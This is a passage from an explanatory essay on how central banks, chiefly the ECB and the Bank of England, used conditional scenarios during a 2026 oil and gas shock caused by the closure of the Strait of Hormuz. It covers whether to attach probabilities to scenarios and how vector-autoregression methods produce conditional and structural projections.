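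She should also describe the competing branches in similar detail. Someone who lists four ways for Canada to break up should also list several ways for it to hold together, such as a lost referendum, a negotiated settlement or a collapse in support for the separatists. The detail will still affect her estimates, but it won't all push them in one direction. The branch for everything else needs separate attention, ideally from someone who hasn't seen the tree and so can list causes without being influenced by its headings.

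It also helps to estimate the probability of a state before writing the story about it, so that the story's details don't influence the number. The conditional forecast comes afterwards, when those details help the forecaster work out how a disruption would affect prices and wages.

Institutions that publish scenarios often give no probabilities. Nobody can then criticize them for probabilities that don't add up, but readers still have to decide how seriously to take each scenario. If readers respond as the forecasters in Istanbul did, they will think a detailed account of a war that raises inflation to a certain level is more likely than a bare statement that inflation might reach that level.

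## The European Central Bank and the Bank of England in the 2026 energy shock

In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England published scenarios and left readers to weigh them. At the end of February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The fighting disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea exit from the Persian Gulf. The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG). Reuters (2026) reported that by 19 March oil prices had nearly doubled since the start of the year. By June the ECB was describing the strait as closed.

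Economists at a central bank can estimate fairly well how crude oil prices feed into petrol prices, but they have no special knowledge of how long a blockade will last. The strait might reopen within weeks or stay shut for months, and a baseline that follows futures prices combines these outcomes into a single path that may match neither.

The baseline also went out of date almost at once. In December, the ECB (2026) had forecast that euro area inflation would average 1.9% in 2026. Using futures prices up to 4 March, which implied that oil would peak at a quarterly average of $79 a barrel, staff put it at 2.3%. Using prices up to 11 March, which implied a peak of about $90, they got 2.6%. On 19 March, when the ECB published that figure, Brent crude touched $119, according to investingLive's *ECB scenarios highlight a disasterous inflation scenario* (2026).

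The ECB normally surrounds its projections with uncertainty bands calculated from its past forecast errors. In March it left them out because it didn't think past errors were a reliable guide to the uncertainty in this outlook, and it published two alternative scenarios instead.

### How staff built the March scenarios

For each scenario, ECB staff started with the share of Hormuz oil and LNG flows lost in the second quarter. They calculated the effect on energy prices using published estimates of how strongly prices respond to lost supply. They then used a global model to estimate the effect on trade and a euro area model to estimate the effect on growth and inflation. They represented wider uncertainty by a rise in the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in American shares.

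| March 2026 | Baseline | Adverse | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz energy flows lost, second quarter | no explicit assumption | 40% | 60% |
| Supply starts to recover | no explicit assumption | after the third quarter of 2026 | first quarter of 2027 |
| Peak oil price, per barrel | $90 | $119 | $145 |
| Peak gas price, per megawatt-hour | €50 | €87 | €106 |
| Rise in the VIX, points | 4.4 | 10 | 14 |
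| Inflation in 2026, 2027, 2028 | 2.6%, 2.0%, 2.1% | 3.5%, 2.1%, 1.6% | 4.4%, 4.8%, 2.8% |
| Growth in 2026, 2027, 2028 | 0.9%, 1.3%, 1.4% | 0.6%, 1.2%, 1.6% | 0.4%, 0.9%, 1.9% |

In the adverse scenario, a blockade does little further damage to oil and gas installations, so supply recovers quickly once the blockade ends. In the severe scenario, military action destroys some of these installations.

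The international spillovers came mainly through energy prices, because the euro area sells little to the Gulf. Oil has a world market, so a shortage raises its price everywhere. Gas markets are more regional, and most Gulf gas goes to Asia. In a shortage, Asian buyers would compete with Europeans for other supplies, while prices in the United States would rise less. Staff also expected nervous investors to make borrowing more expensive. In the severe scenario, the extra interest that banks pay on their bonds rises by about 0.7 percentage points at its peak, and bank shares fall by 10%.

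The assumption that mattered most was how strongly higher energy costs would affect other prices and wages. They raise the price of goods and services such as bread and haulage (indirect effects), and workers then ask for higher pay to make up for the loss (second-round effects). The ECB's models, estimated mostly on calmer years, predict modest effects of both kinds, but the effects were much larger after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Staff therefore set their strength somewhere between the models' usual values and those of 2022, and closer to 2022 in the severe scenario. In *The outlook for the euro area economy* (2026), Lane, the ECB's chief economist, presented thresholds at one, two and three standard deviations of the yearly change in energy prices, with pass-through becoming more than proportional as shocks grow. The March baseline was close to the middle threshold.

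The two scenarios differ much less in 2026 than afterwards. Oil peaks at 33% above the baseline in the adverse scenario and 62% above it in the severe one, and the effect on 2026 inflation doubles from 0.9 to 1.8 points. In 2027 the effect is 0.1 points in the adverse scenario and 2.8 points in the severe one. By then energy prices have returned to the baseline path in the adverse scenario, and their fall pulls inflation down. In the severe scenario oil still costs $103 at the end of 2028, and wages have begun to rise in response to higher prices. How long the disruption lasts and how wages react therefore matter more than how high oil prices peak.

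### The treatment of interest rates

Staff assumed that neither the ECB nor governments would do anything in the scenarios beyond what was already in the baseline, where interest rates follow market expectations. The 4.8% inflation in the severe scenario is therefore conditional on both a severe shock and a central bank that doesn't respond to it, which is very unlikely if such a shock happens. The ECB acknowledged that tighter monetary policy or government subsidies would probably offset some of the inflation.

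This also explains why growth in 2028 is half a point higher in the severe scenario than in the baseline. Wages have caught up by then, and borrowing is cheap in real terms because interest rates haven't risen with inflation.

The assumption makes sense for a committee deciding on interest rates, which wants to know what would happen if it did nothing more. That is a question about an intervention. A trade union preparing for wage talks wants to know what inflation to expect if the war gets worse, and the 4.8% is probably too high for that purpose. The union needs a forecast that includes the ECB's likely reaction, but the ECB didn't publish one.

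### June and September

In mid-April, ECB policymaker Boris Vujčić said energy prices were very close to the baseline, according to investingLive's *ECB's Vujcic*. By late May, oil prices had risen further and markets expected the disruption to last longer. Staff raised the baseline and added a third, milder scenario in which oil prices return to normal faster than futures implied.

| | Inflation 2026 | Inflation 2027 | Inflation 2028 | Growth 2026 | Growth 2027 | Growth 2028 |
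|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, milder | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| June, baseline | 3.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| June, adverse | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| June, severe | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| September, baseline | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The ECB changed its "adverse" scenario between March and June. The March version had a sharp energy spike that soon reversed and left inflation in 2027 only 0.1 percentage points above the baseline. In the June version the energy shock lasted longer, and the gap for 2027 was 0.7 points. Redrawing scenarios every quarter keeps them relevant, but readers can't follow one scenario from publication to outcome, or tell from the labels whether the ECB has become more worried.

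The ECB said that its June scenarios "are not forecasts" and that staff attached no probabilities to them. But staff had changed how they chose energy prices. According to the notes to Lane's *Outlook for the euro area economy* (2026), they based the energy prices in the June and September scenarios on percentiles taken on 21 May and 19 August. If these percentiles came from options prices, as those in the March report did, they contain a rough market estimate of how likely such prices were. For example, options traders give the price at the 95th percentile about a 5% chance of being exceeded.

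A percentile taken from options prices isn't the probability of the scenario. Options prices include a premium for insurance against bad outcomes, so they tend to overstate the chance of very expensive oil. The percentile also applies to the price on one date, whereas a scenario includes a whole price path and the reaction of wages. Still, the percentile would let the ECB tell readers roughly how unusual its energy assumptions were without estimating the chance of a ceasefire.

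The ECB raised interest rates by a quarter of a point in June. In a statement reproduced in Funds Society's *ECB raises interest rates by 25 basis points*, it called the decision appropriate "across the various scenarios". It raised rates by another quarter of a point in September, taking its policy rate to 2.5%. Its president, Christine Lagarde, said this decision was "appropriate for all three" of the new scenarios, according to Il Foglio's *The ECB raises interest rates* (2026).

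If an action is the best one in every scenario, the committee doesn't need to know how likely each scenario is to choose it. This argument is stronger for the first rate rise than for later decisions. One quarter-point rise might be sensible whether inflation is heading for 1.8% or 5.3% in 2027, because the committee can stop there or go on to ten. But even the first rise is debatable in the milder scenario, where inflation stays below the 2% target for two years. To call a rise appropriate in that case, the committee must make a judgment that isn't in the scenario figures, either that a small shortfall does less harm than letting inflation take hold or that it could reverse the rise in time.

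### How the scenarios compared with events

By September most of the year's data were in, so the September projection for 2026 is a fair estimate of the outcome. Projected inflation was 3.0%, a little under halfway from the March baseline (2.6%) to the March adverse scenario (3.5%). For 2027 the September projection was 2.5%, higher than in the March adverse scenario and far below the severe one. The shock was turning out smaller in its first year than in the adverse scenario and more persistent afterwards, a combination that none of the March scenarios contained.

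In the March baseline, staff expected gas prices to peak at €50 in the second quarter and then fall. According to Il Foglio, they were close to €80 on 10 September, not far below the adverse scenario's peak but a quarter later. The new baseline was also out of date on the day it appeared. Continuum Economics' *ECB Hikes by 25bp to 2.5%, leaves the door open* (2026) notes that the new projections did not take account of the latest surge in oil prices and bond yields.

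The September projection for growth in 2026 was 0.9%, the same as the March baseline, even though energy had become more expensive than the baseline assumed. By the ECB's March reasoning, the higher energy prices should have lowered growth. The largest change was in exports. Staff had expected them to grow by 1.2% in 2026 and by September expected 2.1%, while imports in the rest of the world were on course to grow 2.7 percentage points faster than staff had forecast in December. The growth forecast seems to have held up because the errors on energy prices and foreign demand cancelled out, so the unchanged 0.9% makes the March projection look more accurate than it was.

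These comparisons are a little unfair to the scenarios. The September figures include the ECB's rate rises and the energy support governments had adopted since March, but the scenarios left out any such response.

### The Bank of England gives up a single forecast

The Bank of England had more to change than the ECB, because for almost thirty years it was known for presenting its central forecast as a *fan chart*. It first published its inflation forecast this way in 1996, with shaded bands that widen further into the future. The Bank's policymakers chose the most likely path, the width of the fan and whether it leaned up or down, and each band represented a stated share of the probability. A fan chart is a predictive distribution, so it gives the probabilities that the ECB's scenarios lack. Over many forecasts, anyone can check whether inflation fell inside the bands as often as the stated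 probabilities implied.

But a fan shows that inflation could be 5% without showing whether oil, wages or a fall in the pound would be the cause, and the right response differs in each case. The shape the Bank used also has a single peak, so it could lean to one side but couldn't show two separate clusters of outcomes, such as one for an open strait and one for a closed strait.

The Bank's fan charts were also conditional. They usually assumed that interest rates would follow the path markets expected, even when policymakers had no intention of following it. If the forecast showed inflation below 2% after two or three years, experienced readers took it as a sign that the Bank thought markets expected too many rate rises. This is an indirect way to communicate about policy, and it only works for people who know how to interpret the forecast.

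After UK inflation passed 11% in 2022, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his April 2024 report, he advised the Bank to abandon fan charts, which he thought conveyed little to the public that it couldn't say more directly. Kwakkel, Auping and van den End note in *Identifying scenarios of interest under deep uncertainty* (2026) that he also recommended putting less weight on the baseline and adding scenarios to show the risks from unexpected shocks. In November 2025 the Bank published two scenarios alongside its central projection, one with more persistent inflation and another with weaker demand.

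Five months later, in April 2026, the Bank of England went further because of the war. It produced forecasts for three scenarios and, according to Reuters (2026), moved away from a single forecast. UK inflation had already reached 3.3% in March, Governor Andrew Bailey said in his opening remarks at the *Monetary Policy Press Conference* (2026).

In scenario A, the least inflationary, energy prices follow futures, and households cut spending more than they usually do when real incomes fall. Weak demand and the short shock prevent second-round effects. Inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026 and then falls to slightly below 2%. Oil peaks at $108 a barrel in scenario B and above $127 in scenario C.

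Scenario A uses the energy prices that would normally go into a baseline, but the Bank did not call it one and gave readers three paths without ranking them. The ECB did publish a baseline, so its readers knew which path staff regarded as central, even though staff attached no probability to it.

The policymakers still had to choose one interest rate. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April, they voted 8–1 to keep it at 3.75%; the dissenter wanted 4%. Michael Brown, an analyst at the broker Pepperstone, complained in *April 2026 BoE Review* (2026) that the scenarios were "too disparate to provide any signal at all".

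The Bank of England soon returned to a central projection, which its July report presents alongside scenarios and simulations of how interest rates might respond. The vote was still to hold rates, but by 6–3. A central bank can apparently do without a baseline for one meeting in an emergency, but doing so for long is harder, if only because governments and companies need one set of numbers for their budgets.

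### Canada and Sweden

The Bank of Canada had faced similar uncertainty a year earlier. In April 2025 nobody knew which tariffs the United States would keep, so the bank replaced its usual forecast with two scenarios. In one, negotiations removed most of the tariffs, and growth stalled only briefly. In the other, a long trade war put Canada into recession and pushed inflation above 3% in 2026. The bank didn't assign a probability to either scenario, and it left its interest rate unchanged. It returned to a base-case forecast that October.

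Both banks stopped publishing a single forecast when the outlook depended on a few decisions by foreign governments. Normally, a forecaster faces many small, unrelated surprises that partly cancel out, so a central path with a band around it describes the outlook well. When one decision dominates, most of the variance in outcomes comes from differences between scenarios.

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has published a forecast of its own policy rate since 2007, and it now also gives a rate path for each scenario. Readers can see what the bank expects to happen to inflation if energy prices stay high and how it would set rates in response. A Swedish trade union therefore gets information that its counterpart in the euro area doesn't. But a rate path may look like a promise, and if energy prices stay high and the bank does something else, it has to explain why.

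Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund supports the general idea in *Current Issues in Forward Guidance* (2026). He argues that central banks that committed to low rates in the 2010s found those commitments damaging when supply shocks raised inflation after the pandemic. A central bank that ties its statements about future rates to specific scenarios can explain how it would react without promising any one path for rates.

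Scenario analysis is becoming more important at central banks. As Kwakkel and colleagues note, the ECB stressed this in its 2025 monetary policy strategy review, and it has expanded its use of scenarios in recent years.

### What a conditional projection lets outsiders check

When an unconditional forecast fails, outsiders learn only that it was wrong. A conditional projection comes with its assumptions, so they can ask whether the assumptions failed or the reasoning did. Write f for the method that turns a path for energy prices into a forecast of inflation. Then

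outcome − f(assumed path) = [f(actual path) − f(assumed path)] + [outcome − f(actual path)]

The left side is the total error. The first bracket on the right is the part due to wrong assumptions, and the second is the error that would have remained if the forecaster had known energy prices in advance.

ECB staff have measured how much their energy price assumptions contributed to the worst inflation forecast errors in the bank's history. In December 2021 they forecast inflation of 4.1% for the first quarter of 2022 and 3.2% for the whole year, but it reached 6.1% and 8.4%. In an analysis published in 2022, they attributed roughly three quarters of their recent short-term errors to energy prices that differed from the assumptions. If that share applies to the first quarter of 2022, the assumptions caused about 1.5 points of the 2.0-point error, and staff who had known energy prices in advance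 would have forecast only about 5.6%.

The remaining half point mattered because part of it reflected energy costs spreading to other prices faster than the models predicted. Staff tried to correct this weakness, which they could not have identified from the total error alone, by strengthening the indirect and second-round effects in their 2026 scenarios.

The split depends on f, so a model that exaggerates the effect of energy prices will attribute too much of the error to the assumptions. It also tends to make the forecaster look better than it should. The ECB chose to use futures prices, and learning that the reasoning had been sound did not help a household that relied on the 3.2%. When assumptions account for most of the errors year after year, as they still did in 2025, the sensible response is to question how the bank chooses them, or at least to show what happens under others.

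Scenarios allow a similar check before the outcome is known, because they show how strongly an institution thinks one thing affects another. In August 2025 the Bank of England published multipliers, which estimate how much an oil price rise of a given size changes output and inflation. According to Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions*, the *Financial Times* applied them to the Bank's February 2026 forecasts, using the energy prices from the Bank's April scenarios. The results differed sharply from what the Bank had published. In the April report, growth hardly changed between scenarios, although the multipliers were three to four times as large as other central banks'.

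The April scenarios may still be right. The old multipliers may have been too large, or other assumptions may have offset the effect of the oil price, as extra household caution does in scenario A. The Bank would have to say which. But the criticism is specific enough to answer, and nobody could have made it about a single growth forecast that didn't state an oil price.

Forecasters outside central banks are harder to check in this way. Respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters for the third quarter (ECB, 2026) expected euro area inflation of 2.7% in 2026, compared with 3.0% in the June baseline. They could choose their own energy price assumptions, so their answers are probably closer to unconditional forecasts. The difference of 0.3 points might mean that they expected cheaper oil or that they expected the same oil price to raise inflation less, and the survey averages don't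 show which.

### Whether to publish probabilities

The main argument for leaving probabilities out is that nobody has good ones. Kwakkel and colleagues define fundamental uncertainty as a situation in which people don't know enough to assign probabilities. The closure of Hormuz is a plausible example, because it has no close precedent and its length depended on decisions by a few governments at war. A statistical model fitted to past oil prices contains no information about those decisions, and central bank economists have no better access to them than the public does.

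A related worry is that a probability would look more precise than it was. If the ECB had given the severe scenario a 15% chance, journalists would have reported the 15% as a finding and traders would have bet on the next revision. Members of a central bank's committee may also disagree, and a number they could all accept might not be what any of them believed. Announcing a high probability of severe inflation could also make it more likely, if firms and workers raised prices and wages in response.

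Kwakkel and colleagues propose a way to find important scenarios without estimating how likely they are. They set a range for each uncertain input, in their case financial variables such as market stress, and draw many combinations from those ranges. A model turns each combination into a forecast of inflation and growth. They then select the results that would trouble a policymaker and identify the combinations that produced them. Central banks normally choose a scenario first and then calculate its effects, so they can miss a harmful combination that nobody thought of.

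Applying this to the euro area, they found that larger models that fit past data better tended to produce a narrower range of outcomes, so a bank that trusts its best-fitting model may overlook extreme risks. They also warn that the more details a bank fixes in a scenario, the fewer possible futures the scenario covers. The ECB's severe scenario fixes the lost energy flows, the damage, the VIX and the response of wages, so events were never likely to match it closely in every respect.

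However, the method still depends on assumptions about probability. It treats every draw within the chosen ranges as equally likely, and somebody has to choose those ranges. Doubling the upper limit for market stress would fill the sample with crises. The results are best used to identify dangerous combinations, because they can't reliably show how often to expect them.

Critics who object that a scenario without a probability can't be wrong are half right. A scenario combines two claims, that a certain state is worth considering and that certain results would follow from it. The second claim can be wrong even without a probability. If 40% of the flows through Hormuz had stopped for two quarters and inflation hadn't moved, the adverse scenario would have been wrong. But nobody can test the first claim. A bank that publishes mild, adverse and severe scenarios every quarter will always have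 one that resembles the outcome, and it can point to that one afterwards. If the ECB had put the chance of its adverse and severe scenarios at 5% in March, the events of the summer would have counted against it.

The other objection is that unweighted scenarios don't tell anyone what to do. Suppose that raising interest rates early would prevent four units of harm if the shock persists, but would do one unit of harm if it fades. With p for the probability that it persists, an early rise is worthwhile when

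4p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 20%. A committee that votes to hold rates, and accepts these figures for the harm, has in effect decided that p is below 20%. Refusing to state a probability keeps that judgement private, but the committee has still made it. The eight members who voted to hold in London and the one who voted to raise may have read the same three scenarios and weighted them differently, though they may also have disagreed about the harm.

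The same calculation weakens the argument from false precision. The committee doesn't need to know whether p is 31% or 34%, only whether it is above 20%, so a range of 25% to 50% would be enough. Deep uncertainty is a much better reason to give a wide range than to give no probability at all. It justifies giving none only when the honest range extends so far on both sides of 20% that it couldn't help with the decision, and the public would benefit from hearing that too.

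Withholding the probabilities of its scenarios does more to protect a central bank's reputation than to help its readers, who have to weigh the scenarios anyway and mostly know less than the staff who wrote them. The bank could give readers much of the guidance they need without putting an official number on the length of a war. It could say which scenario it thinks most likely, report where its assumed energy prices fall in the distribution implied by options prices, or let committee members publish their own weights. Economists have also developed statistical methods for weighting scenarios. In November 2026 the ECB published Fonseca's *Narratives and risks* (2026), which presents a quantitative toolkit for evaluating scenarios and applies it to the Middle East conflict.

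## Projecting the economy along an assumed oil price path

After a central bank has chosen a path for the oil price, its staff have to estimate inflation and growth along it. For the Hormuz scenarios, ECB staff combined several models with judgment about how wages would respond. A forecaster can also rely mostly on past data, measuring how oil prices, inflation, growth and interest rates have moved together and projecting that pattern along the chosen path.

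### From a path to a forecast

Economists usually do this with a *vector autoregression* (VAR), a set of equations that predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables:

yₜ = a + A₁yₜ₋₁ + A₂yₜ₋₂ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + uₜ

The term yₜ lists the values of all the variables in quarter t, and the economist estimates a and the A's from past data. The last term, uₜ, lists the surprises, the part of each variable that past values don't predict. For an unconditional forecast, she runs the equations forward with surprises that average zero. For a conditional forecast, she fixes the path of one variable and works out what surprises in that variable would produce that path. Surprises in different variables tend to occur together, so she also adjusts the expected surprises in all the other variables.

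The adjustment is simple if the variables have a joint normal distribution. Write π for inflation and x for the oil price, with means μ, standard deviations σ and a correlation of ρ between them. Then

E[π | x] = μ_π + ρ (σ_π / σₓ)(x − μₓ)

Var(π | x) = σ_π² (1 − ρ²)

Suppose inflation has a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and its correlation with the oil price is 0.5. If the oil price is two standard deviations above its mean, expected inflation is 2.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 3.5%. The variance of inflation given the oil price is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the standard deviation falls only to 0.87 points, and a forecaster who knew the oil price exactly would be nearly as uncertain about inflation as before.

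These formulas work like a scenario tree with a branch for every possible oil price. The conditional forecasts always average back to 2.5%, and the total variance of 1 splits into 0.75 within scenarios and 0.25 between them. A VAR therefore automatically produces the coherent forecasts that survey respondents struggled to give, even if the numbers in it are badly wrong.

The normal distribution also imposes two restrictions that a person drawing a tree could avoid. First, doubling the rise in the oil price always doubles its effect on inflation, although ECB staff think large energy shocks have more than proportional effects. Second, the standard deviation is 0.87 whatever the oil price does, so an extreme scenario is no more uncertain than a mild one. The economists who forecast the effects of AI, by contrast, considered their most extreme scenario more uncertain.

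A path covers several quarters, and a surprise in one quarter affects the next. Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, give formulas for a two-variable model that also work for oil and inflation. Suppose surprises in both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Half of inflation's deviation from the unconditional forecast carries over to the next quarter, as does 80% of the oil price's deviation. The oil price's deviation also adds 0.2 times its size to inflation in the next quarter.

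If oil is 2 units above its forecast next quarter, expected inflation is 1 point higher. Without further surprises, oil would be 1.6 units above its forecast in the second quarter, and inflation would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9 points higher. A scenario that keeps oil 2 units above its forecast needs a second surprise of 0.4, which adds 0.2 points to inflation, for a total effect of 1.1 points. A scenario in which oil stays expensive therefore assumes a series of new surprises.

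Doan, Litterman and Sims (1984) showed how to calculate such forecasts for larger models by finding the future surprises with the smallest sum of squares that would produce the assumed path. Waggoner and Zha (1998), in *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, proved that this method gives the mean of the conditional distribution. They also showed how to calculate the rest of the distribution, which economists had mostly left out, and how to allow for uncertainty about the model's estimated parameters.

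Waggoner and Zha distinguish hard conditions, which fix a variable at an exact value, from soft conditions, which only keep it within a range. A range is often closer to what a forecaster believes, but forecasts with soft conditions used to be very slow to calculate. Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues (2024) report in *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* that the older method took up to 459 minutes for a small model with one soft condition, while their method took one or two minutes. Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues (2026) extend the approach in *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* to conditions on events, such as the probability of a recession or the number of bank failures.

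Hard conditions can make a forecast look too precise. In the inflation example, the standard deviation is 0.87 when the oil price is fixed at two standard deviations above its mean. If the forecaster instead expects that price but is as uncertain about it as usual, the variance of inflation is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, the same as in the unconditional forecast.

### Why the forecaster has to state the cause

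The correlation of 0.5 averages over all the reasons oil prices rose in the past, including supply cuts by producers and higher demand from a booming world economy. *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez, 2018; final version 2021) develops a general method for separating these cases. It defines a structural scenario as a path for one or more variables, together with a list of the *structural shocks*, or identified economic causes, that may deviate from their usual distribution to produce that path.

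A model with two shocks shows why the cause matters. Let s be a cut in oil supply and d a rise in demand, both independent and with a standard normal distribution, and let

oil price = s + d

growth = −0.5s + 0.5d

Both shocks raise the oil price by the same amount, but a supply cut lowers growth and a rise in demand increases it. Suppose the scenario sets the oil price at 2. If any combination of the supply shock s and the demand shock d can produce that price, the one with the smallest sum of squares is s = 1 and d = 1, since 1² + 1² = 2 while 2² + 0² = 4. Expected growth is then −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. If supply alone must produce the price, s averages 2, d averages 0, and expected growth is −1. If demand alone must produce it, expected growth is +1.

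The range around the growth forecast also widens. When the supply shock is chosen to keep the oil price on the assumed path, demand keeps its usual distribution and the supply shock makes up the difference, s = 2 − d. Substituting this into the growth equation gives −1 + d, which has a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.71 for the unconditional forecast. The scenario is more uncertain because when demand is stronger, a smaller supply cut is needed to reach the assumed price, and both raise growth.

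A trader who knows only that oil has become expensive should expect growth of 0. A finance minister who knows that a blockade has closed a strait, and has no reason to think demand is unusual, should expect −1. Both have conditioned correctly on what they know. The minister's forecast is close to an estimate of what happens under an intervention, like the forecast for a central bank that will raise rates whatever happens to oil.

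Antolin-Diaz and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with interest rates. They assumed that the US Federal Reserve would cut its policy rate to 1% and keep it there for two years. When they conditioned only on that path, output growth and inflation were lower than in the unconditional forecast, because the Fed has usually set low rates when the economy was weak. When they required the path to come only from monetary policy shocks, which are rate changes that the Fed's normal reactions to the economy don't explain, growth and inflation were both higher than in the unconditional forecast.

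To get the second kind of answer, the forecaster needs assumptions that the data can't test. In the supply and demand model, the oil price and growth have variances of 2 and 0.5 and no correlation. Another economist could propose that the oil price is 1.41a and growth is 0.71b, where a and b are independent standard normal shocks. This model implies the same variances and correlation, so no amount of data on oil and growth could distinguish the two. But if a alone produces the assumed oil price path, expected growth is 0 rather than −1.

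Economists choose between such models using outside knowledge. They may keep only models in which a supply cut raises oil prices and lowers output, or use a series that directly measures news about oil supply. Waggoner and Zha proved that a forecast conditioned only on the path of a variable doesn't depend on this choice, which helps explain why economists used such forecasts for so long without stating what caused the assumed path.

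### Four explanations of the same oil prices

In *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs* (July 2026), Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer applied these ideas to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. They used 37 quarterly US variables from 1965 to 2025 and identified ten structural shocks: demand, investment, financial conditions, monetary policy, government spending, technology, labour supply, wage bargaining, the oil price and consumer sentiment. The oil price shock in their model raises oil prices and inflation and lowers output, so it represents a supply disruption. Each variable also has an *idiosyncratic component*, which covers movements that none of the ten shocks explain, including measurement error.

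Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer took three oil price paths, for closures of increasing length, from a 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper. All three begin with the same jump in price. The price then starts to fall in the moderate path but rises for two more quarters in the severe path. They kept each path fixed and varied only which shocks were allowed to produce it. The table gives their results, where "divergence" measures how unusual the required shocks are.

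| What may produce the path | Initial oil price shock, standard deviations | Peak effect on inflation, severe path | Effect on growth | Divergence, moderate to severe path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any shock or idiosyncratic component | 1.8 to 1.9 | about +1.5 points | higher at first | 6.5 to 11.2 |
| Any of the ten shocks | 3.4 to 3.5 | about +3 points | higher at first | 13.1 to 22.7 |
| The oil price shock or any idiosyncratic component | 2.4 to 2.6 | +0.8 points | at most 0.5 points either way | 9.1 to 15.6 |
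| The oil price shock alone | about 6 | about +2 points | up to about 1 point lower | 25.7 to 45.7 |

With no restriction on the cause, the most likely explanation of the oil price path combines an oil price shock with a boom in investment, finance and consumer confidence. At its peak, growth is 1 to 2.5 percentage points higher than in the unconditional forecast, whether the forecast allows only the ten shocks to contribute or any source at all. This is a reasonable inference, since oil has often become expensive because the economy was doing well. But it poorly describes what happens when a war closes a shipping route, and a government that relied on it in that case would prepare for the wrong problem.

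Attributing the path to the oil price shock alone produces higher inflation and slower growth, the combination people fear from a blockade. In the severe scenario, inflation peaks at 5%. The peak is higher, at 5.7%, when all ten shocks can contribute, because the boom in demand then raises prices too.

Even so, the median forecast does not show a recession. Annual growth falls to between 1.3% and 1.5% at its lowest, then recovers as oil gets cheaper. But in the adverse and severe scenarios, the probability of a contraction is more than one in four if the oil price shock alone is responsible.

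If the idiosyncratic component of the oil price is allowed to contribute, it accounts for at least as much of the initial jump as the oil price shock does. The rest of the economy then hardly reacts, because by construction an idiosyncratic movement in oil has no immediate connection with anything else. When the oil price shock and the idiosyncratic components together produce the assumed path, inflation peaks only 0.3 to 0.8 points above the unconditional forecast. The economist must therefore both specify supply as the cause and prevent unexplained noise from producing most of the price rise.

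The shock is as large as six standard deviations because the oil price shock explains only about 30% of the variance of past surprises in the oil price. One standard deviation of the shock therefore moves the price by √0.3, or about 0.55, of a typical surprise, and six standard deviations move it by about 3.3 typical surprises. A price jump of that size is already very unusual, and attributing all of it to one shock nearly doubles the number of standard deviations, from 3.3 to six.

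Under a normal distribution, a shock at least that large in that direction would occur in about one quarter in a billion. A disruption on this scale was a real possibility, particularly with the strait closed, so a model with normal shocks of constant size gives far too little probability to extreme events in the oil market. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer acknowledge that their model is linear, keeps the size of shocks constant and uses a single method to identify them. Their estimates also combine decades when the United States depended heavily on imported oil with recent years when it has been a net exporter, and the same shock may do less damage to growth now.

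### Measuring how strained a scenario is

Antolin-Diaz and colleagues propose judging a scenario's plausibility by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the study of AI risk used to score questions. Here it measures how far the shocks required by a scenario depart from their usual distribution. If the scenario changes only the means of independent standard normal shocks, the divergence is half the sum of the squared changes:

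divergence = ½ (δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

In the supply and demand model, an oil price of 2 requires the shocks to diverge from their unconditional distribution by ½ (1² + 1²) = 1 if both can contribute, and by ½ × 2² = 2 if only the supply shock can. These figures count only changes in the shocks' means. Changes in their spread add to the total.

Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer note that the square root of twice the divergence gives the size of a single shock that would be equally unusual. For the severe oil path, that size is 4.7 standard deviations when anything may contribute, 6.7 when any of the ten shocks may, and 9.6 when only the oil price shock may. The last figure is larger than six because the path needs further shocks after the initial one.

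Antolin-Diaz and colleagues also translate the divergence into a comparison between a fair coin and a biased one. If a scenario involves m separate shocks, the equivalent coin lands heads with probability

κ = ½ (1 + √(1 − e^(−2 × divergence / m)))

A κ near 0.5 means the shocks look normal, and a κ near 1 means they are extremely distorted. By this measure, the oil scenarios look mild when Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer let the path come from any source, from the ten shocks, or from the oil price shock alone, with κ between 0.56 and 0.65 in all of these cases.

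κ stays this low despite a shock of six standard deviations because the formula averages over every shock in the forecast. Each quarter has 47 shocks, ten structural and 37 idiosyncratic, and the forecast covers 20 quarters, so m is 940. A shift of six standard deviations in one shock has a divergence of 18. If it were the only shock, κ would be almost exactly 1, but among 940 shocks it is 0.60. Cutting the forecast from 20 quarters to ten would raise the highest value from 0.65 to 0.71, with no change to the oil price or the economy in those ten quarters.

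Antolin-Diaz and colleagues had good reason to average, because otherwise a scenario that shifted every shock slightly would look impossible in a model with enough variables. But the average can hide one enormous shock among hundreds of ordinary ones, so it makes sense to report the largest required shock as well.

A low divergence is also weak evidence that an explanation is right. The measure compares a scenario with past data, not with current news, so it favours a demand boom over a supply disruption even when everyone knows the strait is closed. It can't supply the missing branch probabilities. It is more useful for comparing the severity of scenarios with the same cause, or for showing an economist that she is using a model far outside the conditions in which she estimated it.

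### Whether people would behave as they did before

A conditional projection from a VAR assumes that people will keep reacting as they did in the past. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that this assumption can fail when policy changes, because households and firms base their decisions partly on how they expect policymakers to act. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

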